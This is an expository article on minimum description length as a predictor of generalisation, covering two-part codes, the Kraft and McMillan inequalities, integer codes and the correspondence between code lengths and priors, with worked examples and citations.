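# Minimum description length as a predictor of generalisation, and how the Kraft inequality turns a code into a prior

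## What the minimum description length principle says

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method for choosing between competing explanations of data. Under MDL, the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and the details of the data it doesn't account for. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Occam's razor gives no rule for choosing between a simple explanation and a complicated one that fits slightly better. MDL can compare the two because it measures both complexity and fit in bits, as Roos explains in the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle*.

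Another reason machine learning researchers care about description length is that it may indicate how well a learned rule will work on unseen data. The argument uses a theorem called the Kraft inequality to turn codes into probabilities, then uses those probabilities to derive a limit on error.

### Learning from examples

A learning machine is a procedure that takes in examples and outputs a rule. In the simplest setting, each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. The rule predicts a label for any input. A hypothesis, written h, is one rule that the machine could output, such as a decision tree or a neural network with every weight fixed. A loss is a number that scores a prediction against the true label. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is an error rate.

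The training error of a hypothesis is its error rate on the examples the machine learned from. Its population error is its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. Researchers cannot observe the population error directly, so they hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure the error on those.

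A model with low training error can still predict new data poorly. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates this by fitting curves to points on a graph. A straight line may miss an obvious bend in the data. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can always pass exactly through n points, but it usually swings wildly between them. On a second batch of points from the same source, that polynomial tends to do very badly, while a third-degree polynomial with a small error on the original points does much better. The polynomial of degree n − 1 overfits, meaning that it reproduces accidents of the sample along with the pattern.

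### The two-part code

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. A code gives each possible message its own string of bits. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, introduce MDL as a problem about sending messages. A sender and a receiver have the same table of inputs, but only the sender has the column of labels. The sender must convey that column exactly, in as few bits as possible, using a code they agreed on in advance.

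The sender could transmit the labels one by one. If the labels depend on the inputs, though, it may be cheaper to transmit a rule and then correct its mistakes. This is a two-part code, and the length of the message is

L(h) + L(D | h).

The MDL principle is to choose the hypothesis h that minimises L(h) + L(D | h). L(h), the description length of the hypothesis, is the number of bits the code uses to state h. L(D | h) is the number of bits a receiver who already has h needs to recover the labels D. The inputs add no bits, because the sender and receiver both have them already and the aim is only to learn how labels depend on inputs.

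Quinlan and Rivest call the communication problem an artifice, and their real objective is a decision tree that classifies new objects accurately. The artifice is useful because it gives a way to decide whether a refinement is worthwhile. An extra branch in a tree, or an extra coefficient in a polynomial, adds to L(h), so it is worth including only if it reduces L(D | h) by more. A branch that captures a strong and common pattern meets this condition, but one that accounts for two odd cases generally adds more to L(h) than it removes from L(D | h).

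Many hypotheses, including neural networks, output probabilities instead of a single label. The second part of the description then normally uses −log₂ p bits for each label to which h gave probability p. That is 1 bit for a label given probability 50%, about 0.07 bits at 95%, and about 4.3 bits at 5%.

### A worked example

Suppose the table lists 1,000 emails. Sent literally, the labels take 1,000 bits.

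Now suppose a short rule, based on a few features of the sender and the text, gets 950 of the labels right, and that the agreed code states this rule in 40 bits. The sender still has to identify the 50 exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest's scheme does this in two steps. First the sender states how many exceptions there are. This number need never exceed 500, because a rule that is wrong more often than right can be reversed. That leaves 501 possibilities, so stating the number takes log₂ 501, or about 9, bits. Then the sender states which 50 of the 1,000 labels are the exceptions. There are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50, so identifying one takes 282 bits.

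Finally, suppose a long rule with many special cases gets every label right and takes 400 bits to state. The sender still needs the same 9 bits to say that there are no exceptions.

| Message | Rule, L(h) | Labels given the rule, L(D \| h) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels sent literally | none | 1,000 | 1,000 bits |
| Short rule, 50 exceptions | 40 | 9 + 282 | 331 bits |
| Long rule, no exceptions | 400 | 9 | 409 bits |

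(The count leaves out the bit or two that would tell the receiver which kind of message to expect.) The short rule gives a shorter total message than the long rule, although its training error is 5% and the long rule's is zero. The margin depends on the length of the long rule. Listing the exceptions takes between five and six bits per exception, so a perfect rule would give the shorter message if the code could state it in fewer than 322 bits. If instead the labels were coin tosses with no relation to the emails, a typical rule would get about half of them wrong. Listing 500 exceptions takes 1,004 bits, not counting the rule itself, so sending the labels literally would take fewer bits.

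Quinlan and Rivest work through a much smaller, real table, which describes 14 Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and labels each as suitable or unsuitable for an unspecified activity. A decision tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly. Their code needs 18.2 bits for that tree and another 5.6 to report that none of its leaves has exceptions. The total is 23.8 bits, whereas writing out the column of labels directly takes 14. Splitting the mornings by humidity alone leaves exceptions that take 11.9 bits to encode, and stating the split takes another 7. The tree with the shortest total description is a single leaf that labels every morning suitable, at about 16 bits. With only 14 examples, no pattern saves enough bits to offset those needed to state it, so Quinlan and Rivest accept that, on this evidence, it is best to guess "suitable" for a new morning whatever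 the weather.

All of these figures depend on the code. Under another code the short email rule might take 400 bits and the long one 40, which would reverse the choice. Quinlan and Rivest warn that a wasteful code for trees produces trees that are too small, and a wasteful code for exceptions produces trees that are too large. Grünwald calls the two-part version "crude" MDL because it has no rule for choosing the code for hypotheses. Later versions, which he calls "refined", avoid much of this difficulty by encoding the data with a whole family of hypotheses at once, without stating any single one. The two-part code is still the simplest version, and the length of a hypothesis is easiest to see in it.

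### Origins

Several people arrived at the idea independently. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. One of his proposals gives each sequence a prior probability (a probability assigned before seeing any data) that depends on the lengths of the programs that make a universal computer produce it. Sequences with short programs get high probabilities.

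*Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965) defines the complexity of a single object as the length of the shortest program that outputs it, a quantity now known as Kolmogorov complexity. The usual theory of information deals with messages drawn at random from a source, and Kolmogorov doubted that it made sense to treat *War and Peace* as a random draw from a set of possible novels. The length depends on the programming language, but for any two suitable languages the difference stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of language to differ by hundreds of bits, which is negligible for a long novel but not for a table of 14 Saturdays. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so practical versions of MDL use more limited codes with lengths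 that can be calculated.

Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, took up a problem from taxonomy, which was how to sort a set of things into natural classes using measurements of each thing, without knowing the classes beforehand. They proposed that the best classification is the one that permits the shortest record of all the measurements, where the record describes both the classes and how each thing deviates from its class. They also worked out how precisely to state the numbers in the record. For a class of n members with standard deviation σ, the best spacing between the values available for stating the mean is σ√(12/n), because finer spacing adds more bits than it saves. They noticed that the length of the class descriptions acts as minus the logarithm of a prior probability. Wallace and later collaborators developed the approach under the name minimum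 message length.

The name MDL comes from Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. Rissanen considered how many digits it takes to write down a time series with the help of a model. Minimising the number of digits determines both how many parameters the model should have and what their values should be, whereas older methods needed a separate criterion for the number of parameters. With n observations, the best precision for each parameter is again of order 1/√n, as Roos notes, so each parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the description, or about 5 bits when n is 1,000.

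These researchers drew little on each other's work. According to Grünwald, Kolmogorov's paper inspired Rissanen, who did not know of Solomonoff's. Rissanen had come across Wallace's work before publishing in 1978 but developed MDL mostly independently of it. In a seminar talk, *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) recalled that others had taken the earliest steps in the field and that he had learned of them only some years later. The two schools also differ in philosophy. Minimum message length is a Bayesian method, in which the code for hypotheses expresses prior beliefs about what is true. Rissanen rejected the assumption that the data came from any true distribution and regarded a model as a language for describing regularities. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys the work that developed from Rissanen's version, in which the two-part code is now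 one of several ways to turn a family of hypotheses into a single code.

### Three claims about description length

Discussions of MDL and generalisation tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

The minimum description length principle is partly advice to choose the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description. Grünwald says this advice is a strategy, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Critics have objected that the world is complicated, so simple hypotheses are unlikely to be true. Grünwald replies that a simple hypothesis can still be the better choice when the sample is small, because there is too little data to identify the right complicated one.

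Early tests of this advice gave mixed results. Quinlan and Rivest built trees for six data sets from two-thirds of the examples, tested them on the rest, and compared them with those of an established method called C4. They judged that the MDL trees compared favourably, but these had the lower test error on only one data set, though the difference was small on three others. On the remaining two, the MDL trees had error rates of 17.9% and 20.5%, against 13.6% and 14.9% for C4, and Quinlan and Rivest suspected that these trees were too small. Counting each bit of the exceptions twice produced larger trees and cut the error rates to 11.5% and 13.5%, but they had little theory to justify the change. Quinlan later reported in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (1994) that one common way of applying MDL can yield theories that predict poorly, and proposed an additional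 bias to improve it.

Theorems also connect description length to generalisation. If someone fixes the code before seeing the data, then with high probability a hypothesis with a short description has a population error not far above its training error, although the proven limit may be too loose to be useful. This guarantee can also favour a different hypothesis from the two-part code. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) compares MDL with a selection rule that does have a guarantee, which minimises the training error plus the square root of L(h)/m, where m is the number of examples. Suppose a 200-bit rule fitted all 1,000 email labels. The two-part code would prefer it to the 40-bit rule, because its total length is 209 bits rather than 331. The guaranteed rule would prefer the 40-bit hypothesis,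 which scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, while the 200-bit one scores 0.45. The difference matters when labels are noisy, because plain MDL can then keep choosing a hypothesis worse than the best one available, however many examples it has.

The last claim, that among models people actually train, those with shorter descriptions do better on new data, is empirical. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, offer evidence for it from neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs. They measured the regret, which is the number of extra bits that arise when a network encodes the labels while still learning from them. The regret had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the generalisation gap. That is a strong result about the gap, but a small gap doesn't make a network good, since one that is wrong 40% of the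 time on both old and new examples has no gap. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap that involves the description length of the trained network. The bound does not imply the correlation, because every network in a collection can satisfy it whatever the order of their gaps.

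## Prefix-free codes and the Kraft inequality

A two-part message reaches the receiver as one continuous string of bits. In the email example, the first 40 bits state the short rule and the next 291 list its exceptions, so the receiver has to know where the rule ends to read either part. Only some codes make this possible, and none of them can give every hypothesis a short codeword. The Kraft inequality sets the exact limit on how short the codewords can be.

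### Splitting a run of bits into codewords

A codeword is the string of 0s and 1s that a code assigns to one message. Gallager (2006), in *Coding for Discrete Sources*, calls a code uniquely decodable if different sequences of messages always produce different strings of bits. A code can fail this condition even if all its codewords differ. If the codewords for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 01, the string 01 could mean c or a followed by b. McMillan's *Two Inequalities Implied by Unique Decipherability* (1956) shows the same ambiguity in English without spaces, where "together" could also be "to get her". Spaces remove the ambiguity, but a space is in effect a 27th letter. Similarly, Grünwald points out that a comma between binary codewords would be a third symbol, so the code would no longer be binary.

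A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another codeword. The receiver can read a message from left to right and decode each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives. Those bits can't also be the start of a longer codeword, so there is only one way to decode the message. For example, if a is encoded as 0, b as 11 and c as 10, then 1010011 splits into 10, 10, 0 and 11, which is c, c, a, b.

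Every prefix-free code is therefore uniquely decodable, but some uniquely decodable codes are not prefix-free. These three codes all have codewords of 1, 2 and 2 bits:

| Codewords for a, b, c | Prefix-free? | Uniquely decodable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 11 | yes | yes |
| 0, 01, 11 | no | yes |
| 0, 01, 10 | no | no |

If the letters a, b and c are encoded as 0, 01 and 10, the string 010 could mean a then c, or b then a. Encoding them as 0, 01 and 11 removes the ambiguity, but the receiver may have to wait a long time to decode a letter. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the example of a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. The message starts with a if the number of 1s is even and b if it is odd, so the receiver must reach the end of the run to identify the first letter.

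The codeword lengths determine whether a working code with those lengths exists, but not whether a particular code works, since all three codes have the same lengths.

### The Kraft inequality

There are 2ⁿ binary strings of n bits, so if each has weight 2^(−n), the strings of any one length have a total weight of 1. The two one-bit strings contribute ½ each, the four two-bit strings contribute ¼ each, and so on. The strings of 1 to 100 bits therefore have a total weight of 100, and the total over all binary strings is infinite, but the codewords of a prefix-free code have a total weight of at most 1.

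The inequality takes its name from Kraft (1949), in *A device for quantizing, grouping, and coding amplitude-modulated pulses*, a master's thesis in electrical engineering at MIT. For any prefix-free binary code with codeword lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and so on,

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + 2^(−ℓ₃) + … ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the Kraft sum, which cannot exceed 1. A one-bit codeword adds 1/2 to the sum, and a ten-bit codeword adds 1/1,024. Short codewords add more because each codeword rules out every longer string that begins with it, and a larger share of longer strings begin with a short codeword.

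The proof gives each codeword its own interval. We start with [0, 1), which includes 0 but not 1, and read the codeword from the left, keeping the left half of the current interval at each 0 and the right half at each 1. Each bit halves the width, so a codeword of ℓ bits leads to an interval of width 2^(−ℓ). The University of Helsinki's *Kraft's and McMillan's Inequalities* uses the string 1011 as an example. This string leads to [1/2, 1), then [1/2, 3/4), then [5/8, 3/4), and then [11/16, 3/4), which has width 1/16.

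Take any two codewords of a prefix-free code. Neither is the beginning of the other, so there is a first position at which they differ. They lead to the same interval until that position, where one leads to its left half and the other to its right half, so their final intervals cannot overlap. All the codewords therefore have separate intervals inside an interval of width 1, and the widths cannot add up to more than 1. Goldfeld (2011), in *Proof of Kraft's Inequality*, prefers this argument to an earlier one because it doesn't require the set of codewords to be finite. That matters for MDL, where the set of possible hypotheses is often infinite.

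### Building a code from its lengths

The converse is also true. For any list of whole-number lengths with a Kraft sum of at most 1, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths. Gallager proves this by constructing one:

1. Sort the lengths from shortest to longest.
2. Starting at 0, lay intervals of width 2^(−ℓ) side by side in that order. They all fit below 1, because the Kraft sum is at most 1.
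3. Write the left end of each interval as a binary fraction with ℓ digits after the point. Those digits are the codeword.

The last step works because the lengths are sorted. The left end of an interval is the sum of the widths before it, and every earlier width is a whole multiple of the current one, so ℓ binary digits are enough to write the left end exactly. Without sorting, an interval of width ½ might start at ¼, and repeatedly halving the unit interval never produces that interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, no codeword is the beginning of another. Filmus (2013), in *Universal Codes of the Natural Numbers*, also states the result for infinite lists of lengths. These can still be sorted because a finite Kraft sum allows only finitely many codewords of each length.

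Three small cases show what can happen:

| Lengths | Kraft sum | Codewords |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1 | 0, 10, 110, 111 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 7/8 | 0, 10, 1100, 1101 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4 | impossible |

With lengths 1, 2, 3, 3, the left ends are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and the intervals fill the line from 0 to 1, leaving no room for a fifth codeword. Such a code is called complete. Lengths 1, 2, 4, 4 leave the stretch from 7/8 to 1 empty. The designer could assign 111 to a fifth message, or shorten both four-bit codewords to three bits, which gives the complete code above. The Helsinki notes prove that every finite prefix-free code with a Kraft sum below 1 can be made complete by shortening codewords, so a sum below 1 means that some codewords are longer than necessary. With lengths 1, 1, 2, the codewords 0 and 1 fill the line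 and leave no room for a third.

### McMillan's theorem

McMillan proved that the Kraft sum of every uniquely decodable code is at most 1, so the limit also applies to uniquely decodable codes that are not prefix-free. He credited J. L. Doob with observing, in a discussion at a 1955 conference, that the inequality holds for prefix-free codes. McMillan's proof for all uniquely decodable codes used complex analysis. Karush later found a much shorter proof, which *On McMillan's theorem about uniquely decipherable codes* (Foldes, 2008) restates and extends.

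Let K be the Kraft sum of a finite uniquely decodable code whose longest codeword has m bits, and multiply K by itself k times. Expanding the product gives one term for every sequence of k codewords, and that term is 2 to the power of minus the sequence's total length. Different sequences produce different strings, so at most 2ⁿ sequences can have a total length of n bits, and together their terms contribute at most 1. The total length is at least k and at most mk, which leaves no more than mk possible values. Hence

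Kᵏ ≤ mk, for every k.

If K were greater than 1, the left side would grow exponentially with k while the right side grew only in proportion to k, and the inequality would eventually fail. So K is at most 1. The same bound holds for an infinite code because it holds for every finite subset of the codewords.

For example, codeword lengths of 1, 1 and 2 bits give a Kraft sum of 5/4. A sequence of 12 codewords has a total length from 12 to 24 bits, which is 13 possible values. If every sequence produced a different string of bits, each value would contribute at most 1 to the expanded product, so (5/4)^12 would be at most 13. But it is about 14.6, so for any three codewords of these lengths, two different sequences of 12 codewords must produce the same string.

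McMillan's theorem and the construction from lengths imply that any uniquely decodable code has a prefix-free counterpart with the same codeword lengths. MDL uses only the lengths, not the codewords themselves, so Grünwald loses nothing by considering only prefix-free codes. The lengths can also be read as probabilities, because they define weights that add up to at most 1.

### The cost of marking the end

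A codeword of a prefix-free code is self-delimiting, meaning that the receiver can tell from its bits where it ends. This requires extra bits when the receiver doesn't know the codeword's length in advance. The standard example is a code for the positive integers.

Ordinary binary notation is not a prefix-free code for the positive integers. It represents 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 10, 11 and 100, so the codeword for 1 is a prefix of all the others. Half of the binary strings of each length start with a 1 and so represent an integer, which means that each length adds ½ to the Kraft sum and the total is infinite. Unary notation, which represents n as n − 1 zeros followed by a 1, is prefix-free and complete, but it needs n bits to encode n, which is impractical for large integers such as a million.

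Peter Elias's codes, published in 1975, are far shorter. His gamma code writes n in binary and puts zeros in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits. The receiver counts the zeros before the first 1 and then knows how many digits to read. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which has ten digits, so its gamma codeword is nine zeros followed by those ten digits, or 19 bits. In general, the length is 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, where the brackets mean rounding down.

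Nearly half of a gamma codeword uses unary to encode the number of binary digits. The delta code encodes that number in gamma code instead. Since 1,000 has ten binary digits, its delta codeword is the gamma codeword for ten, 0001010, followed by the nine digits after the leading 1, for a total of 16 bits. The omega code extends this by encoding the length of the number, the length of that length, and so on down to 1.

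Allison, Konagurthu and Schmidt (2019), in *On Universal Codes for Integers*, compare the omega code with one that Wallace devised from binary trees. Wallace's code writes out a tree from the root, with 1 for each fork and 0 for each leaf. The string ends as soon as the zeros outnumber the ones by one, so its length doesn't need to be stated separately. The code lists all binary trees in order of size and uses the string for the n-th tree as the codeword for n.

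| Integer | Binary digits | Gamma | Delta | Omega | Wallace tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 665 | 349 | 349 | 345 |

None of these codes has the shortest codeword for every integer. Filmus proves that no code is best even for large integers. Given any complete integer code with lengths that never decrease, one can construct another that eventually saves more than any fixed number of bits. But the lengths cannot all be as short as log₂ n, because the Kraft sum would then be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which is infinite. Lengths of 2 log₂ n + 1 satisfy the Kraft inequality, because their Kraft sum is about 0.82, half the sum of 1/n².

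Integer codes can also encode hypotheses. Allison and colleagues suggest listing the hypotheses in order of decreasing plausibility and giving the i-th hypothesis the codeword for i. Elias called a code universal if assigning shorter codewords to more probable messages keeps the average length within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the probabilities are. With a universal code, the designer needs only the order of the hypotheses, not their exact probabilities.

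### When the length is known in advance

The same method makes any raw string self-delimiting. To send a string of L bits, send the gamma codeword for L and then the string. The total is at most

L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits.

This makes the infinite sum finite. Without the extra bits, the strings of each length L contribute 1 to the sum. The extra bits multiply that contribution by 2^(−g(L)), where g(L) is the length of L's gamma codeword, and these factors add up to exactly 1 over all L.

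In the email example, the 40 and 400 bits for the two rules must be lengths in a prefix-free code. If they were the lengths of raw strings, stating those lengths with gamma codewords would add 11 and 17 bits. The totals would rise from 331 to 342 and from 409 to 426, so the short rule would still have the lower total. Grünwald notes that a language's programs form a prefix-free code if every valid program must finish with a halt instruction or a closing bracket. Such a language needs no separate statement of length, but the bits of the end marker count towards the description length.

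There is no overhead when both sides know the length beforehand. A fixed-length code is always prefix-free, because a string can't be the beginning of a different string of the same length. The set of all strings of exactly L bits has a Kraft sum of 1, the maximum the inequality allows. A fixed-length code needs log₂ M bits, rounded up, to identify one of M possible messages. The count of exceptions in the email example has a fixed length of 9 bits, so it needs no mark to show where it ends. Partial knowledge of the length also helps. If the receiver knows only that a raw string has between 1 and 1,000 bits, a fixed-length code can state the length in 10 bits.

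Neural networks usually fall under the fixed-length case, because the designer chooses the number of parameters before training. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for language models that assumes a prefix-free code. It takes the description length to be the number of parameters times a fixed number of bits per parameter, with nothing added to mark the end. A billion parameters at 3 bits each take three billion bits, and even a gamma codeword for the length would add only 63 more.

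## From code lengths to a prior

Codeword lengths and probabilities obey similar limits. The probabilities of a set of alternatives add up to 1, and for a prefix-free code the quantities 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. Each of those quantities can therefore serve as the weight of a hypothesis:

P(h) = 2^(−L(h)).

These weights are the description-length prior. Every extra bit in a codeword halves the weight. The 40-bit email rule has a weight of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, and the weight of the 400-bit rule is smaller by a factor of 2^360. Grünwald calls the correspondence between codes and probability distributions the most important observation in the tutorial. It also lets us turn a probability distribution into a code.

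### The missing mass

Weights that add up to 1 or less form a sub-distribution, and any shortfall from 1 is the missing mass. The code with lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 4 bits has a Kraft sum of 7/8, so its missing mass is 1/8.

The missing eighth is the probability that random coin tosses never spell out a codeword. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the digits form a codeword. A particular codeword of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), because each of the ℓ tosses has to land the right way. P(h) is therefore the probability that the tosses spell out the codeword for h. The codewords for these four lengths were 0, 10, 1100 and 1101. If the first three tosses are all tails, which happens one time in eight, the digits 111 can never grow into a codeword. Grünwald similarly treats missing mass as the probability of an imagined outcome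 that never occurs.

Dividing every weight by the Kraft sum, Z, would produce a proper probability distribution. In this example Z is 7/8, and the weights become 4/7, 2/7, 1/14 and 1/14. Since Z is never more than 1, the division never lowers a weight. It multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it never changes which of two hypotheses has more weight. It shortens every description by log₂(1/Z) bits, which is 0.19 bits here.

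An error bound is looser for a hypothesis with a smaller weight. Skipping the division of the weights by their sum, Z, therefore gives a bound that is slightly looser than necessary but still true. This is convenient because Z can be hard to calculate when there are infinitely many hypotheses.

### From a prior back to a code

Now start with a probability distribution over the hypotheses and look for a code. The ideal codeword length for h is −log₂ P(h). This is seldom a whole number, so the designer rounds it up. Rounding up makes 2^(−length) smaller, so the Kraft sum stays at or below 1, and a prefix-free code with the rounded lengths must exist. Here is an example with four hypotheses:

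| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Ideal length | Rounded length | Weight under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.500 |
| b | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.250 |
| c | 0.10 | 3.32 | 4 | 0.063 |
| d | 0.05 | 4.32 | 5 | 0.031 |

Each rounded length is less than one bit above the ideal, so each new weight is more than half of the original probability. Because of the rounding, the new weights add up to only 27/32. The designer could use up the missing mass by shortening the codewords for c and d to three bits each.

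If the four hypotheses occurred with these probabilities, the rounded code would use 1.75 bits on average. The ideal lengths average 1.49 bits, which is the entropy of the distribution, and no prefix-free code can have a lower average. In general, the rounded code's average is at most one bit above the entropy (Vitányi and Li, 2008, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

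Rounding a code length up to a whole number of bits can add almost one bit, which is little for a whole hypothesis but a lot if repeated for every label in a table. A label to which a rule gave probability 95% has an ideal length of 0.07 bits, but its codeword needs at least one bit. Grünwald instead builds one code for entire columns of labels. Suppose a rule gives the correct label a probability of 95% for 950 emails and 5% for the other 50. The ideal length of the whole column is 286.4 bits, which rounds up to 287, whereas encoding the labels one at a time would take at least 1,000 bits.

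Because the loss is so small, Grünwald drops the requirement that lengths be whole numbers. Any function L counts as a code length function if the sum of 2^(−L(h)) is at most 1. The description length of a hypothesis is then the negative logarithm of its weight. For instance, equal weights on M hypotheses give each one a length of log₂ M bits.

### Short codewords are scarce

At most 2^k hypotheses can have a description length of k bits or less. Each of them has a weight of at least 2^(−k), so more than 2^k of them would have a total weight above 1.

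The Kraft inequality allows at most 1,024 hypotheses of 10 bits or less, and about 1.1 trillion of 40 bits or less. There are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, ways to label a table of 1,000 emails, so hypotheses of 40 bits or less can fit only a tiny fraction of those labellings perfectly.

The same count limits how far anyone can compress data. If n coin tosses produce a string of n bits, the probability that a given code shortens it by 20 bits or more is below one in a million. Grünwald adds that this limit holds only for a code designed before the tosses. Afterwards, anyone can design a code that gives the observed string the codeword 1. Similarly, someone who has already seen the data could give a one-bit codeword to whichever hypothesis fits best.

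Even a prior that nobody derived from a code can give at most 2^k hypotheses a probability of 2^(−k) or more, so any prior over an infinite list gives very small weights to all but a finite number of hypotheses. The corresponding code gives the favoured hypotheses the short codewords, and in this sense every non-uniform prior prefers short descriptions. This preference is only meaningful if there is an independent reason for choosing that code, and whether any description language is the right one is a separate dispute.

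### Long claims can be probable

The description-length prior assigns a weight to each hypothesis, which is a complete rule. Most claims people make are true under many hypotheses. A claim's prior probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that make it true, so it does not necessarily fall as the claim gets longer.

If A, B, C and D are statements about the unknown rule, "A and B and C and D" takes about as long to state as "A or B or C or D", but it is never more probable and is usually much less probable. A claim and its negation can differ even more. If a rule's only codeword has 1,000 bits, the claim that it is the right rule has a weight of 2^(−1,000), while its negation is about as long and has practically all the weight. Short claims can also be improbable. For example, "The right rule is the first one with a codeword longer than a trillion bits" picks out a single rule with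 a weight below 2^(−1,000,000,000,000).

None of this conflicts with the Kraft inequality, which concerns codewords for alternatives that exclude each other. Claims overlap, so their probabilities can add up to far more than 1. A claim can therefore be complicated to state without being improbable.

### Continuous parameters

Codewords are finite strings, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than finite strings, so no code can have a codeword for every possible bias of a coin, let alone for every setting of a model with many continuous parameters. Similarly, a smooth prior over the real numbers gives each exact value a probability of zero, which corresponds to an infinite codeword length. So the designer has to choose a grid of permitted values and encode a point on it.

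Grünwald works through this for Markov chains, which model a sequence by making the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the chain needs one parameter for each of the 2^k possible patterns of k symbols. The encoding starts with k, written in a code for the integers, followed by the parameters. For a sequence of n symbols, counts between 0 and n determine the best-fitting parameter values. A simple grid contains only those values, and each parameter takes log₂(n + 1) bits. With 1,000 symbols that is about 10 bits, so a third-order chain, which has eight parameters, takes about 80 bits plus a few more to encode k.

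This grid is finer than it needs to be. Rissanen's spacing, of order 1/√n, roughly halves the code length, to 5 bits per parameter. The coarser grid has about 32 values per parameter instead of 1,001, so each value gets a larger share of the prior.

The spacing depends on the number of observations, n, but not on their values, so the prior is still fixed before anyone sees the data. But Grünwald warns against letting the code vary freely with n. For each n, a designer could choose a code that covers only Markov chains of order n − 1 with every parameter equal to 0 or 1, and gives them all codewords of the same length. Minimising the two-part code length would then always select the chain that fits best, and would overfit however much data there was.

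A computer stores a neural network's parameters at a fixed precision, so they already lie on a grid, although usually a much finer one than the data justify. Some codes instead base the code length on the volume of parameter settings that fit the data almost equally well.

### Programs as codewords

The most general code describes each hypothesis h by the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs it on a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can. The length of this program in bits is K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity of h restricted to self-delimiting programs. The weights 2^(−K(h)) are known as the Solomonoff prior.

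Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework. The standard guidelines for choosing a prior can fail in complicated situations, and Solomonoff supplied a single formal rule that covers all of them. Vitányi and Li state a theorem that supports this claim. For every prefix-free code that a computer can decode, there is a constant c such that no object's codeword is more than c bits shorter than its Kolmogorov complexity K. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives every hypothesis at least 2^(−c) times the weight it would have under that code. The constant is roughly the length of a program for the decoder, so the guarantee is weak for a hypothesis much shorter than that program.

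*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with this prior. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, although the priors from different computers converge as data accumulate. It also can't be computed, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

We can approximate K(h) from above by running all programs in parallel, for longer and longer, and recording the length of the shortest one that has output h so far. This record can only go down, and it eventually reaches K(h), but in general we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and might either output h later or never stop. Programs that never stop also make the total weight strictly less than 1, because coin tosses that spell out such a program never produce a hypothesis.

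An upper bound on K(h) is enough for a guarantee. Replacing K(h) with a larger number lowers the weight of h, so the weights still add up to at most 1, and the error bound is looser but still valid. A researcher can therefore compress a model with ordinary software, add the length of the decompression program and any bits needed to mark the end, and use the total as a description length.

Upper bounds are less reliable for comparing hypotheses, because a long compressed file may have a much shorter description that the compressor did not find. For example, a short program can print the digits of π to any required length, but a general-purpose compressor finds no pattern in them. If a model's parameters followed such a pattern, its measured length could be enormous even though its Kolmogorov complexity was tiny.

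### Several codewords for one hypothesis

A hypothesis can have more than one codeword. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of a function that sorts lists. Bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort can each be implemented in many ways, but all the resulting programs compute the same function.

The weight of a hypothesis with several codewords can come from its shortest codeword alone or from the sum of the weights of all its codewords. If a hypothesis has codewords of 3, 4 and 4 bits, the shortest alone gives it a weight of 1/8. The sum is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4, which corresponds to a length of 2 bits. Both methods produce a sub-distribution, because the weights of all codewords over all hypotheses add up to the Kraft sum, which is at most 1. The summed weight is never smaller than the shortest codeword's weight, so it would give a bound at least as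 tight, but it requires knowing every codeword for the hypothesis.

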